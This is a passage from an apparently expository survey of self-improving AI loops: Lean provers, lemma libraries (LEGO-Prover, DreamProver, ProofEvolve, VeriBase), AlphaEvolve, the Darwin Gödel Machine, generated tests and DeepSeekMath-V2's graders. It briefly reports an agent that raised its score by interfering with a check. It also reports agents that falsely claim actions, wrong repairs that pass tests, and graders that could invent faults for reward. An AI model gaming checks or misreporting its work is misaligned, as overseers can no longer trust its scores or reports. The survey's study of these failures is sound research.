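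NanoProof shows that the basic method works with less than a ten-thousandth of AlphaProof's computing power. Kripner and Straka trained a one-billion-parameter model from scratch, then ran the loop for 45 hours on about 97,000 machine-translated statements. Three separate runs solved between 51.2% and 51.6% of miniF2F's validation problems, so chance had little effect on the result. The final model solved 50.8% of the test problems with 16 attempts at each. Kripner and Straka lacked the resources for the runs that would show how much of this came from the loop. They recheck every final proof separately in Lean, because an interface that skipped the kernel had accepted 12 invalid proofs.

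### Tidying proofs before training on them

Lean accepts clumsy proofs as long as they are correct, and a model that trains on clumsy proofs will learn to write more of them. Many of these systems therefore select for brevity as well as correctness. STP gives less weight to long proofs and to proofs that Lean is slow to check. NanoProof removes steps one at a time and keeps the shorter version whenever it still works. In one run this shortened 59% of the proofs with more than one step, and in one case it cut a proof from 30 steps to three.

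*ImProver 2* (Ahuja, Rowney and colleagues, 2026) turns this tidying into a training loop. Its model rewrites proofs that Lean has already accepted, and each rewrite is scored on its length, its division into smaller lemmas, or how few outside lemmas it names. The model then trains on pairs of better and worse rewrites. Mixing old rewrites with new ones is meant to prevent model collapse. The resulting seven-billion-parameter model outperformed far larger ones from the same family. Ahuja and colleagues point out that the scores alone don't establish that people would prefer the new proofs or that provers would learn more from them.

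### What OProver's ablations measure

OProver, which adds accepted proofs to both its searchable memory and its training corpus, improved on miniF2F in every round, but unevenly. The smaller model gained 0.8 points in its second round and 4.8 in its third. These gains don't follow the steady decline that Polu and colleagues found, but two or three rounds are too few to show a trend.

*OProver* reports that its starting corpus came from running other open-source provers on public problems and on problems translated from web pages and code repositories. The model trained on this corpus before the loop began, so even its score before the first round partly reflects what the other provers could do.

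The team then switched off parts of the finished system. The table gives the larger model's success rates with 32 tries per problem.

| Benchmark | Full system | No revision | No revision or memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| miniF2F (high-school competitions) | 93.3% | 88.4% | 87.9% |
| ProverBench (mixed) | 58.2% | 52.0% | 51.1% |
| ProofNet (undergraduate theorems) | 33.2% | 25.8% | 24.7% |
| MathOlympiadBench (recent competitions) | 22.8% | 16.5% | 14.8% |
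| PutnamBench (undergraduate competition) | 11.3% | 7.0% | 5.9% |

The gain from revision may partly reflect extra computing time, since the full system can revise each of its 32 tries several times, while the version without revision writes only 32 proofs. A fairer test fixes the total number of proofs and varies how many of them are revisions. On four of the five benchmarks, using up to 16 rounds of revision solved more problems than making more fresh starts, except at the smallest totals. On the fifth, PutnamBench, with 256 proofs per problem, the system solved 11.3% of the problems with eight rounds and 10.7% with 16, because the longer chains left room for fewer fresh starts.

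None of this measures the effect of the feedback loop. Removing the memory from a finished model shows how much it relies on stored proofs at that moment, but little about what it learned from them during training. No experiment continues training for the same number of rounds without adding new proofs to the memory or the corpus, so the rising scores could come from the recycled proofs or from more training on the original material.

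### Where benchmark scores stand

Scores on miniF2F's test problems have risen from the 36.6% that Polu and colleagues reported in 2023, with 64 searches per problem, to the 99.6% that Kripner and Straka cite for a system called Seed-Prover. They describe the benchmark as saturated. With scores this close to 100%, it can no longer show whether one loop's gains compound faster than another's.

PutnamBench leaves more room for improvement. STP solved eight of the benchmark's 644 problems with 3,200 attempts at each. OProver solved 11.3% with 32 attempts at each, the best result in its paper's comparison of open-weight models, which anyone can download. The comparison doesn't include closed systems, which may score higher.

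Little of this rise can be credited to self-training alone. The starting models have improved greatly, and a "try" can mean a single proof, a long search, or a chain of revisions. Kripner and Straka add that many provers are built on large general models with private training data, so outsiders can't check whether that data included the benchmark problems.

### New ability or more reliable ability

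*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) argues that reinforcement learning only makes a model more reliable on problems it could already solve. The study compared models before and after training and counted a problem as solvable if any of a given number of attempts succeeded. It concludes that every line of reasoning in the trained models was already present in the original ones, and that after training the models could no longer solve some problems they had been able to solve before.

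Training can improve a model's success rate with one attempt per problem but reduce it with many, as an invented example shows. Before training, a model solves problem A in 10% of attempts and problem B in 1%. Training raises A to 60% and lowers B to 0.1%. With one attempt at each problem, the average success rate rises from 5.5% to about 30%. With 256 attempts at each, the original model is nearly certain to solve A and has a 92% chance of solving B, for an average of 96%. The trained model is also nearly certain to solve A but has only a 23% chance of solving B, so its average is 61%.

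He, Fried and Welleck (2025), in *Rewarding the Unlikely*, found this pattern in Lean. They trained DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-SFT, the same starting model as STP, with the most common form of reinforcement learning for language models. For each theorem, the model writes 32 proofs, and training makes those that score above the group's average more likely. On 200 theorems held back for testing, the trained model did much better than the original with up to 16 attempts per theorem, but worse with several hundred.

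Andre He and colleagues traced the loss to which correct proofs training favored. If a model has a chance p of solving a problem, its chance of at least one success in N attempts is 1 − (1 − p)<sup>N</sup>. With 512 attempts, a problem with p = 1/2 is almost certain to be solved, so improvement has to come from problems where p is near 1/512. The researchers ranked the correct proofs by how likely the original model had been to write them. Training usually raised the probability of the most likely proofs and almost never raised that of the least likely, although all of them had earned the same reward.

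Their remedy is to give unusual correct proofs more reward. In each group, the correct proof that the model was most likely to generate loses about a quarter of its reward, the least likely loses almost nothing, and wrong proofs still earn zero. They also increased the penalty for drifting away from the original model and, in some runs, took more training steps on each batch. The success rate rose substantially when the model had many attempts, but fell slightly when it had only one or two.

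Training made a single pass through the 9,600 theorems, with 32 attempts at each, so the model had never seen a theorem before attempting it. The original model solved 7,707 theorems, the model with standard training solved 7,860, and the best revised version solved 8,065. All three runs made the same number of attempts, so the differences come from what the model had learned on other theorems.

Training on verified proofs therefore need not cause the narrowing. Figures that Dong and Ma collected for miniF2F also support this. All four models in the table come from the same starting model, and DeepSeek trained its own version with the same kind of reinforcement learning that He and colleagues tested.

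| Model | 128 attempts | 3,200 attempts | 25,600 attempts | 102,400 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 50.4% | 53.3% | | |
| DeepSeek's reinforcement learning | 51.6% | 54.9% | 58.4% | 60.2% |
| STP, trained on LeanWorkbook only | 57.2% | 61.1% | | |
| STP, with extra competition and textbook problems | 61.2% | 65.0% | 67.6% | |

DeepSeek's version stayed slightly ahead of the starting model even at 3,200 attempts, so the crossover doesn't appear in every setting. STP's lead over the starting model was 10.8 points at 128 attempts and 11.7 points at 3,200. Even the version of STP trained only on LeanWorkbook solved more problems with 128 attempts than the starting model did with 3,200. STP's lead probably held because it trains only on statements the prover usually fails to prove and keeps producing new ones, so its training keeps reinforcing rare successes.

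Other gains are smaller. *Leanabell-Prover-V2* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2025) trained two strong provers further, using reinforcement learning with Lean's error messages, and raised their miniF2F scores by 3.2 and 2.0 points with 128 attempts per problem. In Polu and colleagues' experiments, eight rounds of expert iteration added 6.3 points on held-out mathlib theorems with one search per theorem but only 3.8 points with 64, which suggests that much of the gain came from more reliably proving theorems the model could already prove sometimes.

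Part of the disagreement is about what "already present" means. A language model normally gives every possible text at least a tiny probability, so every proof is literally present from the start. But if training raises a proof's chance from one in a billion to one in a hundred, no realistic search would have found that proof before training. A claim that a model has gained a new ability therefore makes sense only for a given number of attempts. For example, search alone solved none of the six hardest inequalities that expert iteration solved, but it ran only one search per problem in each round, so a much longer search might have solved some.

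## Experiments that give a prover a growing library of its own lemmas

Some experiments keep the model fixed and let only its library of lemmas grow, because nobody can trace a trained prover's later successes to particular proofs it was trained on. If the system improves, researchers can check whether the new proofs use lemmas from the library. They still have to rule out extra computation as the cause, because a system that writes, revises and searches a library uses much more computation per problem than one that only writes proofs.

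### LEGO-Prover's unused lemmas

*LEGO-Prover* (2023) describes an early system of this kind, built on ChatGPT and the proof assistant Isabelle. Its prover starts from an informal proof, breaks it into steps, and lists lemmas that might help. It then searches the library for similar lemmas and gives the best matches to ChatGPT, which writes the formal proof. Every lemma Isabelle accepts goes into the library. Meanwhile, a component called the evolver tries to prove the listed lemmas and rewrites stored lemmas to make them more general. The system solved 50.0% of miniF2F's test problems, compared with 45.5% for the best earlier system, and collected more than 20,000 lemmas. In an ablation, the new lemmas raised the success rate from 47.1% to 50.4%.

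The proofs show almost no reuse of lemmas. For *Library Learning Doesn't*, Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si (2024) searched the logs that LEGO-Prover's developers had released. Only about 6% of the lemmas were given to the model in a successful attempt, and exactly one appeared word for word in two proofs. In a test on 12 problems, giving each problem its own library reduced the number solved by only one.

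Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si (2025), in *LLM Library Learning Fails*, then reran the system with newer models. With GPT-4o mini, three runs produced 189 successful proofs. Thirteen contained a lemma copied word for word from the library, but no lemma appeared word for word in two proofs. The researchers also looked for inexact copying by measuring how much of a lemma's text reappeared in the same order in a proof. Many lemmas closely matched one proof, but almost none closely matched two.

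An example in *Is This LLM Library Learning?*, the follow-up study by Berlot-Attwell, Sesterhenn and colleagues (2026), suggests why. One stored lemma states that the product (2 + 3)(2² + 3²)(2⁴ + 3⁴)…, continued for n factors, equals 3<sup>2<sup>n</sup></sup> − 2<sup>2<sup>n</sup></sup>. The same pattern holds for any two numbers a and b if the product also includes the factor a − b, which is 1 here. A lemma stated for any a and b could help with many problems, but this one is useful only for problems that involve 2 and 3.

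If the system rarely reused its lemmas, something else must explain its higher scores. Judging by the price of the model calls, each LEGO-Prover attempt used about six times as much computation as an attempt by Draft-Sketch-Prove, a simpler method that asks the model directly for a formal proof, and 14 times as much with the reasoning model o3-mini. The table compares the two methods on miniF2F, first with equal numbers of attempts and then with roughly equal computation.

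| Model | Draft-Sketch-Prove | LEGO-Prover, equal attempts | LEGO-Prover, equal computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 35.9% | 25.8% | 17.5% |
| GPT-4o (a fifth of the problems) | 23.1% | 29.3% | 23.8% |
| o3-mini (a tenth of the problems) | 19.4% | 27.8% | 15.3% |
| Qwen3-14B (a tenth of the problems) | 20.8% | 30.6% | 15.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.2% | 29.0% | 15.7% |

LEGO-Prover wins in four of the five rows when attempts are equal, but it has a clear lead only with Llama 3.1 when computation is equal. In the Llama 3.1 run, only one lemma appeared word for word in more than one proof, so reuse probably doesn't explain the lead. The newer models scored well below LEGO-Prover's original results, but the same lack of reuse appears in the original logs.

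Reuse alone does not guarantee a gain either. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues also tested AgentOptimizer, which writes Python functions for solving mathematics problems. It did reuse its functions, but it scored no better than a simpler agent that cost one-fifth to one-ninth as much to run.

### DreamProver's small libraries

LEGO-Prover's evolver was meant to produce general lemmas, but it rewrote them one at a time. *DreamProver* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) instead derives lemmas from groups of related theorems. It alternates between wake and sleep stages and builds a separate library for each area of mathematics, typically from 100 training problems.

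In the wake stage, a language model attempts the training problems using the current library, which starts empty. If it can't prove a theorem directly, it sketches a proof with gaps and turns each gap into a smaller theorem. The system checks that these smaller theorems, combined with the sketch, prove the original one.

In the sleep stage, the model describes each theorem it has collected, including its subject, its difficulty and the known results that might help prove it. The system groups theorems with similar descriptions and asks the model for general lemmas that would help with each group. It keeps a proposed lemma only if the lemma's logical structure resembles that of a theorem in the group, the library has no very similar lemma, and Lean accepts a proof of it. When the library is full, the system deletes the lemmas it has used least. Each library stays below 100 lemmas so that the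 model can read all of them on every attempt, rather than rely on a search that might miss the one it needs.

Youyuan Zhang and colleagues compared DreamProver with Hilbert, an agent that also splits theorems into smaller ones but keeps nothing from one problem to the next. With GPT-5.3-Codex as the main model in both, DreamProver solved 167 of 303 problems in inequalities, number theory and combinatorics, while Hilbert solved 122. DreamProver also generated about half as much text per test problem, not counting the work of building its libraries.

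The two agents differ in other ways, so DreamProver's ablations are better evidence about the library itself. They cover the 154 inequality problems.

| Version of DreamProver | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Full system | 104 |
| One pass instead of repeated cycles | 76 |
| One pass, without grouping similar theorems | 53 |
| One pass, with lemmas retrieved as in LEGO-Prover | 61 |
| No library | 55 |

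The full library nearly doubled the number of solved problems, whereas the library built without grouping did not increase it. In the full system, the test proofs used 35 of the 41 inequality lemmas a total of 93 times. In number theory, they used 29 of the 75 lemmas a total of 37 times, so most of the lemmas they used appeared only once.

The rise from 76 to 104 is the best sign in these experiments that later cycles build on earlier ones. In early cycles, the system had to break theorems into small, specific pieces. As the library improved, the system could prove more theorems directly, and those proofs gave it better material for general lemmas. But the repeated cycles took more computation than a single pass, and comparing one pass with the finished system can't show whether each cycle added more than the one before.

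### How ProofEvolve stores and checks lemmas

DreamProver collects lemmas in separate training cycles before it attempts the test problems. *ProofEvolve* (Ye, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that adds lemmas while it works, including lemmas from proofs it never finishes.

ProofEvolve represents a partial proof as a graph of goals. Each goal is a statement to prove, together with the assumptions available at that stage. A proof step connects a goal to the smaller goals that remain after the step. Lean accepts the step only after checking that proofs of all the smaller goals would give a proof of the larger one. A goal can have several alternative steps, and it is proved once all the smaller goals under any one of them are proved. A step that leaves no smaller goals proves its goal immediately.

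The graph lets the system score unfinished proofs. A closed goal scores 1, an untouched goal scores 0, and any other goal gets the average score of the smaller goals under its best step. For example, suppose a theorem splits into three goals, two of them closed, and the third splits into two parts, one closed and one untouched. The third goal scores 0.5, and the whole proof scores (1 + 1 + 0.5)/3, or about 0.83. A pass-or-fail check would fail this proof just as it would fail an empty proof. The system usually continues from high-scoring proofs, and works next on the open goal that would raise the score most if closed. It also keeps proofs with different structures so that the search doesn't settle on one approach too early.

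At each turn, the language model proposes splitting a goal into smaller ones, repairing a step that Lean rejected, or applying a lemma from the library. If Lean rejects the change, the system leaves the proof and the library unchanged and saves the error message for a later repair.

When the system proves a goal, it tries to turn that goal into a general lemma. Suppose a theorem is about positive numbers a and b with a + b = 1, and one goal is to show that ab ≤ (a + b)²/4. The proof uses only the fact that (a − b)² can't be negative. The system finds the variables and assumptions that the proof uses and includes only those in the lemma's statement. The lemma therefore holds for all real numbers a and b, because the proof never used the assumptions that they are positive and add up to 1. Lean then checks the lemma from scratch, and the system adds it to the library only if the kernel accepts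 it. The lemma is valid even if the system never proves the original theorem.

This method removes unnecessary assumptions but doesn't replace specific numbers with variables, so it would leave the 2 and 3 in LEGO-Prover's product lemma unchanged.

To reuse a lemma, the system looks for values of the lemma's variables that make its conclusion match an open goal. Lean tries to prove the lemma's assumptions from what is known at that point, and any it can't prove become new goals. The kernel checks the whole step, so a badly chosen lemma wastes time but can't produce a false proof.

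Ye and colleagues prove by induction that the library contains only items that the kernel has accepted, however long the system runs. Suppose that at some point in the run, every stored lemma and every accepted step is valid. The next proposal either fails, which changes nothing, or adds a step and perhaps some lemmas, each of which the kernel has checked, so everything is still valid afterwards. Any proof the system returns is therefore one that the kernel accepts.

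The theorem assumes that the starting library is valid and that the kernel and the Lean environment, including its version of mathlib, never change. The library would therefore need re-checking after a software update. The theorem also can't rule out a bug in the kernel or a statement that doesn't express what people meant, and it doesn't imply that the stored lemmas are useful. ProofEvolve never deletes a lemma, so it relies entirely on its search to find the useful ones.

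Ye and colleagues ran every reported solution through Lean again and listed the assumptions behind it. They excluded proofs that use `native_decide`, a command that relies on compiled code outside the kernel. They found no false acceptances in more than 400 rechecks, which suggests an error rate below 1%. Rechecking with the same kernel can expose faults in the surrounding software, such as the interface that accepted 12 invalid proofs in NanoProof, but not in the kernel itself.

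### How much ProofEvolve's library helps

ProofEvolve, using Claude Opus 4.8, solved 57.8% of problems on average across three competition-level benchmarks. LEAP, an agent that shares lemmas within a theorem but not between theorems, solved 50.5% with the same model and a matched budget. On one of the benchmarks, which has 60 Olympiad-level problems, ProofEvolve solved 32 on average but only 14 when it couldn't apply library lemmas. That drop combines the effects of losing lemma reuse within a theorem and between theorems.

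To isolate the effect of reusing lemmas across theorems, Ye and colleagues built artificial families of problems in which later theorems depend on lemmas from earlier ones. ProofEvolve solved 19.8% of the problems when its library kept growing and 7.3% when the researchers emptied the library before each theorem. The growing library therefore helps when later theorems can use earlier lemmas, but these problems were designed to ensure that they can.

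Real theorems come with no such guarantee. To test these, Ye and colleagues used LeanWorkbook, the machine-translated collection from the STP experiments. An open-weight model, Qwen3.5-397B, made one attempt at each of about 9,600 theorems, and the 5,546 proofs that Lean accepted became the library. The model then made one attempt at each of 744 other theorems, with or without stored proofs in its prompt. To isolate the library's effect, they switched off the graphs, goal splitting and repairs. The stored proofs served only as examples, much as stored proofs do in OProver's memory.

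| Library | Examples in the prompt | Success rate | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 49.5% | |
| 5,546 proofs | 8 at random | 49.6% | 0.1 |
| 1,000 proofs | 8 most similar | 52.8% | 3.3 |
| 2,000 proofs | 8 most similar | 52.2% | 2.6 |
| 4,000 proofs | 8 most similar | 53.7% | 4.2 |
| 5,546 proofs | 8 most similar | 53.4% | 3.9 |
| 5,546 proofs | 64 most similar | 54.8% | 5.3 |

Random examples made almost no difference, so the gain comes from the relevance of the examples, not from a longer prompt. The size of the library mattered much less. The first 1,000 proofs added 3.3 points, and the next 4,546 added only 0.6, which is four or five theorems out of 744. Success rates varied by up to a point between runs, so the 0.6-point increase could be chance.

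These results give little reason to expect compounding. If the system retried the 9,600 source theorems with its full library and gained the same 3.9 percentage points, it would add about 370 proofs and enlarge the library by 7%. Making the library five times larger had hardly any effect, so another 7% would do almost nothing in the following round. In the earlier calculation, where each accepted result brings r new problems within reach, r would be about 0.07, far below the 1 it must exceed for gains to grow.

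The experiment may understate what a growing library can do. The model built the library in a single pass, so no stored proof relied on an earlier one. New proofs also couldn't cite the stored theorems as lemmas. The artificial families allowed both kinds of reuse, but no comparable experiment on real theorems measures the gain over many rounds.

### VeriBase and libraries for software

Competition problems may have too little in common for a library to help much, a possibility Berlot-Attwell and colleagues raised about the benchmarks they studied. Mathlib also already covers many of the facts such problems share. Software is different because many programs sort lists, count items or search text, and far fewer ready-made theorems cover these operations.

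In *VeriBase*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) built libraries for software verification in Lean. For each task, the system has to write a program and prove that it meets a given formal specification. The system solved 3,835 of 4,191 tasks and turned the solutions into a library of 1,609 code definitions and 3,239 theorems.

The main step is generalization. For example, one solution sorts whole numbers by their last digit. The system extracts the part that inserts a number into a sorted list, then rewrites it to work for any kind of item and any sorting rule. It makes the same change to the theorem that insertion neither loses nor duplicates items, and Lean checks the new versions. A later stage, called harvesting, drops code and theorems that resemble nothing in other tasks, merges overlapping ones, and skips any the library already covers.

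Across three benchmarks and three language models, this general library raised the average success rate from 63.0% to 73.0%. Adding smaller libraries built from other tasks in the same benchmarks raised it to 78.5%. DeepSeek V4 Pro built the general library, so the other two models may have benefited from its knowledge. But DeepSeek's own average also rose by about 12 points with that library, so the gain doesn't depend on help from a different model.

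The solutions also provide direct evidence of reuse. Of the 661 successful solutions produced with both kinds of library, 173 refer to a library theorem by name and 117 refer to a piece of library code by name. Actual reuse is probably higher, because these counts leave out indirect uses. One theorem about the maximum of a list came from a problem about the number of chairs in a waiting room and later helped verify a program that finds the best coverage by a set of intervals. The model GLM 5.2 ran out of time on that task without the libraries and finished it in 213 seconds with them.

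In a separate test on large software projects, Zihao Zhang and colleagues removed the supporting theorems that human experts had written. GLM 5.2 solved 62% of the tasks without them, 81% with a library that VeriBase built from other tasks in the same projects, and 84% with the human theorems. Such a library can help a great deal when the human theorems are missing, but it would help much less in a field where people have already written them.

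The effect is similar but smaller for hardware. *CircuitProver* (Yang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports that a library of general lemmas about circuits raised the number of solved tasks from 58 to all 63, with the same model and limit on attempts. Because only five tasks were unsolved without the library, the benchmark could not have shown a larger gain.

### Selection, overlap and cost

VeriBase's ablations test the value of generalization and pruning directly. They use 100 programming tasks and GLM 5.2.

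| Library | Stored items | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 69 |
| Original solutions, unedited | 37,603 | 72 |
| Without generalization | 9,964 | 71 |
| Without harvesting | 17,145 | 65 |
| Code only | 2,042 | 75 |
| Theorems only | 1,399 | 74 |
| Full library | 5,940 | 85 |

Differences of three or four tasks could easily be chance, but the full library's lead is larger than that. The library needed both generalization and harvesting, and lacking either one made it about as useful as no library. DreamProver's ungrouped library failed in the same way. The right item is harder to find in a large collection, and a specific item may not fit the new problem even when the search finds it. The number of stored results is therefore a poor measure of progress. In VeriBase, as in ProofEvolve, returns diminished as the library grew. Going from 100 to 500 source tasks sped up the work considerably,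 but going from 500 to 4,191 mostly added a few more solved tasks.

A library can also look useful because it contains near copies of the test problems. Ye and colleagues removed duplicates from LeanWorkbook by automatic comparison, then asked five language models to look for any that remained. They dropped the 256 of 1,000 test theorems that at least two models flagged, leaving 744. VeriBase's safeguards are weaker. On two benchmarks, its developers excluded test tasks that shared an identification number with a task used to build the general library. The benchmark-specific libraries come from the same collections as the test tasks, so near copies could account for some of the rise from 73.0% to 78.5%.

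A harder test is to compare the library with using the same computation for more attempts, and Ye and colleagues' results allow a rough estimate. Given the eight most similar examples from the full library, the model succeeded 351 times over three runs on theorems it had missed without a library. But the net gain was 3.9 points, or only about 87 successes, so the model must also have failed about 264 times on theorems it had solved without a library. Most of the 351 new successes were probably luck, since the model solves many of these theorems on some attempts and misses them on others.

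If stored proofs rarely make a theorem harder, a second attempt without the library would have solved at least as many new theorems as those 264 misses, a gain of about 12 points. That second attempt would probably have helped about three times as much as the library. The library could still be worth having, because it might improve the second attempt too, and the work of building it can be spread over many later problems.

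VeriBase's test-time comparison was fairer than LEGO-Prover's because the agent had 1,800 seconds per task with or without a library. But that limit doesn't cover building the library. The general library cost about $431 in model calls, and the one for the benchmark in the table cost another $87. For the same money, GLM 5.2 could have made about six more attempts at each of the 100 test tasks. The library's advantage might disappear if the version without a library had been given those attempts. The cost of building the library would matter much less if it were spread over thousands of similar tasks.

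## Loops that rely on tests, scores or trained graders

A proof assistant checked every lemma in the libraries described above, but few tasks allow such checking. People rarely have a complete formal definition of a good scheduling program or an acceptable software repair, and mathematicians mostly write proofs in ordinary language. Loops for such tasks use weaker checkers, such as simulation scores, software tests, or models trained to grade results. These checkers sometimes accept wrong results, so a score can rise because the work improved or because the checker missed more errors, and distinguishing the two requires evidence from outside the loop.

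### AlphaEvolve's store of scored programs

AlphaEvolve is a Google DeepMind system that improves computer programs. A person supplies a working program, marks the parts the system may change, and writes a function that runs a candidate program and returns one or more scores (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025, *AlphaEvolve*). The system draws a program from its store, along with a few others as inspiration, and puts their code and scores into a prompt. A Gemini language model proposes edits. The system runs the edited program, scores it, and adds it to the store.

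AlphaEvolve keeps programs that work differently as well as the top scorers, because a store of only top scorers would fill up with near copies of one idea. In the version that *ThetaEvolve* (2025) describes, when the store is full, the system ranks the programs by measures such as score and diversity and deletes some of them. The language model's weights don't change during a search, so all the gains are in the stored programs.

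To test whether the store matters, Novikov and colleagues ran a version that gave the model the same starting program every time. With the same computing budget, this version did worse on both tasks they tried, which involved multiplying matrices and packing spheres, so extra attempts alone don't explain the results.

Scores are more reliable for some tasks than for others. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The best general method since 1969 had needed 49. A computer can confirm the new method exactly by working through the algebra, so this check is nearly as strong as a proof checker. The engineering tasks in the table have no exact test of quality, and the team added further checks before using the results.

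| What AlphaEvolve changed | How it scored candidates | Further check | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job scheduling in Google's data centers | Simulation of past workloads | Recent workloads kept out of the search, then measurements in real use | Recovers 0.7% of Google's computing capacity |
| Matrix multiplication for training Gemini | Running time on real chips | Half of the input sizes kept out of the search | 23% faster, cutting Gemini's training time by 1% |
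| Attention, a central calculation in language models | Running time, with outputs compared on random inputs | Experts confirmed correctness for all inputs | 32% faster |
| An arithmetic circuit in Google's AI chips | Area and power use | Formal checks and review by chip designers | Unnecessary bits removed |

The team also limited the damage a bad candidate could do. The scheduling program only ranks machines that the existing scheduler has already confirmed can run a job. The program for training Gemini only decides how to divide a large multiplication into smaller ones. In either case, a poor choice wastes time but can't produce a wrong answer.

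Some of these gains feed back into AlphaEvolve, because faster multiplication shortens the training of the models it runs on. Novikov and colleagues call the gains moderate and say that each turn of this larger loop takes months. If ten turns each cut training time by a further 1%, the total reduction would be just under 10%. Faster training doesn't directly make the models better at proposing programs, but training future models on AlphaEvolve's results, as the researchers suggest, could.

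A later update, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), describes the system as a regular tool for designing the company's next AI chips. The system also took two days to find better rules for choosing which data to keep in fast memory, a task that had previously taken people months. These examples show wider use, but they don't measure how much each improvement speeds up the next.

Scores from the search can also be too optimistic. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) used AlphaEvolve to design probes, small classifiers that read a language model's internal activity. The evolved probes beat the starting design by a smaller margin on test data than they had during the search.

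### Agents that rewrite their own code

Unlike AlphaEvolve, which improves other programs, the Darwin Gödel Machine edits its own code. Its name refers to the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's theoretical design for a program that changes its own code only after proving that the change will help. Such proofs are impossible to find in practice, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) judges changes by performance on coding tasks instead.

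The system starts with one coding agent, a small Python program that lets a language model run commands and edit files. The model never changes. At each step, the system picks an agent from its archive, favoring those with high scores and few descendants. That agent reads logs of its test results, proposes a new feature, and adds it to its own code. The modified agent then attempts a set of tasks with automatic tests. It joins the archive as long as it can still edit code, even if it scores below its parent, because a weaker agent may later lead to a better one.

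The first agent solved 20.0% of the tasks it attempted from SWE-bench, a collection of real software faults to repair. After 80 steps, the best agent solved 50.0%. A separate run raised the success rate on Polyglot, a benchmark covering several programming languages, from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents had gained better tools for viewing and editing files. They had also begun to make several attempts at a task and have a model choose the best, so some of the gain may come from extra computation.

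Jenny Zhang and colleagues compared their full system with a version in which the original agent made every modification. That version improved at first but soon leveled off, while the full system kept improving. This suggests that improvements compounded, because agents that became better at coding also became better at modifying agents. A single run on SWE-bench takes about two weeks, so it is hard to repeat the comparison enough times to rule out chance.

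Choosing the best of many agents also favors lucky ones. The winning agent scored 38.0% on the 50 Polyglot tasks used during the search, but 30.7% on the full benchmark. With only 50 tasks, luck alone typically moves a score by six or seven points.

Tests under new conditions suggest that much of the improvement was real. With a newer language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the first agent solved 19.0% of SWE-bench tasks and the evolved agent solved 59.5%. The agent that had evolved on SWE-bench also solved 28.9% of Polyglot, about twice the first agent's score. Evolving on Polyglot helped less on SWE-bench, where the score rose from 20.0% to 24.5%.

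In a separate experiment on reducing false reports of tool use, one agent raised its score by interfering with the check instead of fixing the problem. The agents could not change the rules for choosing parents or keeping descendants. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), some other systems, such as Hyperagents and Gödel Agent, can also rewrite the procedure that makes the modifications. Rewriting that procedure lets a system improve more of its loop, but it also creates more ways for the loop to fail.

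### Tests written by people and by machines

Benchmark tests can contain faults even after careful review. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) reports that 93 developers screened 1,699 SWE-bench tasks and discarded 68.3% of them, many because the tests might reject valid repairs. SWE-bench Verified, the version that the Darwin Gödel Machine used, consists of 500 of the remaining tasks. A year later, an audit found that the tests for 26 of those 500 still accepted wrong repairs.

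Those 26 tasks are only about 5% of the benchmark, but a generator that searches for faults can find many more. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which an automated attacker found wrong repairs that passed the tests for 18.4% of sampled tasks with one attempt and 28.5% with repeated attempts. As the theory predicts, a checker's error rate depends on which answers the generator tries.

Many real tasks have no tests, so Veritas writes them automatically. It gives a coding agent a list of the evidence available to the test, such as a database before and after an attempt. The database takes priority over the attempting agent's own account, since an agent can report that it canceled a booking without doing so. When the evidence includes what the attempting agent did or said, the coding agent can also search a library of 19,603 rules from fields such as law and airline service. The coding agent follows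 nine general principles, including that a correct result must pass even if its form is unexpected.

Daoan Zhang and colleagues checked official tests for faults, then compared the generated tests' verdicts with the official ones. They used Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. If half the attempts are good and the test passes half of all attempts, 90% agreement gives a kappa of 0.8.

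| Benchmark | Veritas | Best of seven other coding agents |
|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench (customer service) | 0.79 | 0.73 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 0.47 | 0.39 |
| TB-Science (scientific computing) | 0.55 | 0.47 |

All eight systems used the same language model. The last two benchmarks were not used to design Veritas, so they are the fairer test. With equal numbers of good and bad attempts, a kappa of 0.47 would mean agreement about 73% of the time, which is too low to rely on in a loop without other checks.

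The generated tests' errors were mostly rejections of correct work, which harm a loop less than accepting incorrect work. But many of the incorrect attempts in this evaluation were simple, such as doing nothing, stopping early, or corrupting one output file. No generator had trained against these tests, so the results can't show how often one would learn to pass them with incorrect work.

Veritas also went through an improvement loop of 32 rounds. In each round, a model or a researcher proposed one edit to the system, which was kept only if it raised Veritas's agreement with the official verdicts on a separate set of tasks. Four of the 32 edits were kept.

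External checks are rare among AI agents that do research. In *Autonomous Research Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) examined 24 working systems and found nine that ran a closed loop. Only one had an externally validated check inside the loop, and it predates agents built on language models.

### DeepSeekMath-V2 and its graders

A loop can also train its own checker. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) did this for proofs in ordinary language, which Lean can't check unless they are translated into its formal language. Checking only the final answer isn't enough, because faulty reasoning can reach a correct answer and many problems ask for a proof with no answer to compare.

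The team collected 17,503 contest problems and had an earlier model write proofs. Mathematicians scored a sample of them, giving 1 for a complete proof, 0.5 for a sound proof with small errors or gaps, and 0 for a fundamentally flawed one. The grader learned to critique each proof and then score it. Its reward was 1 minus the absolute difference between its score and the mathematician's.

Under this reward, the grader could invent a fault in a bad proof, give the right low score, and earn full reward. The team therefore had mathematicians score critiques as well, and trained a second grader to judge whether the faults in a critique exist and justify the score. The first grader's reward then became the product of its score accuracy and the second grader's rating. The second grader's average rating of the critiques rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the accuracy of the first grader's scores stayed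 the same. Because these ratings were part of the first grader's reward, they are not an independent measure of quality.

The generator then trained on the first grader's scores. It also had to review its own proof in the same format as the grader. Leaving out a factor for correct formatting, its reward was

0.76 × (score of the proof) + 0.24 × (quality of the self-review)

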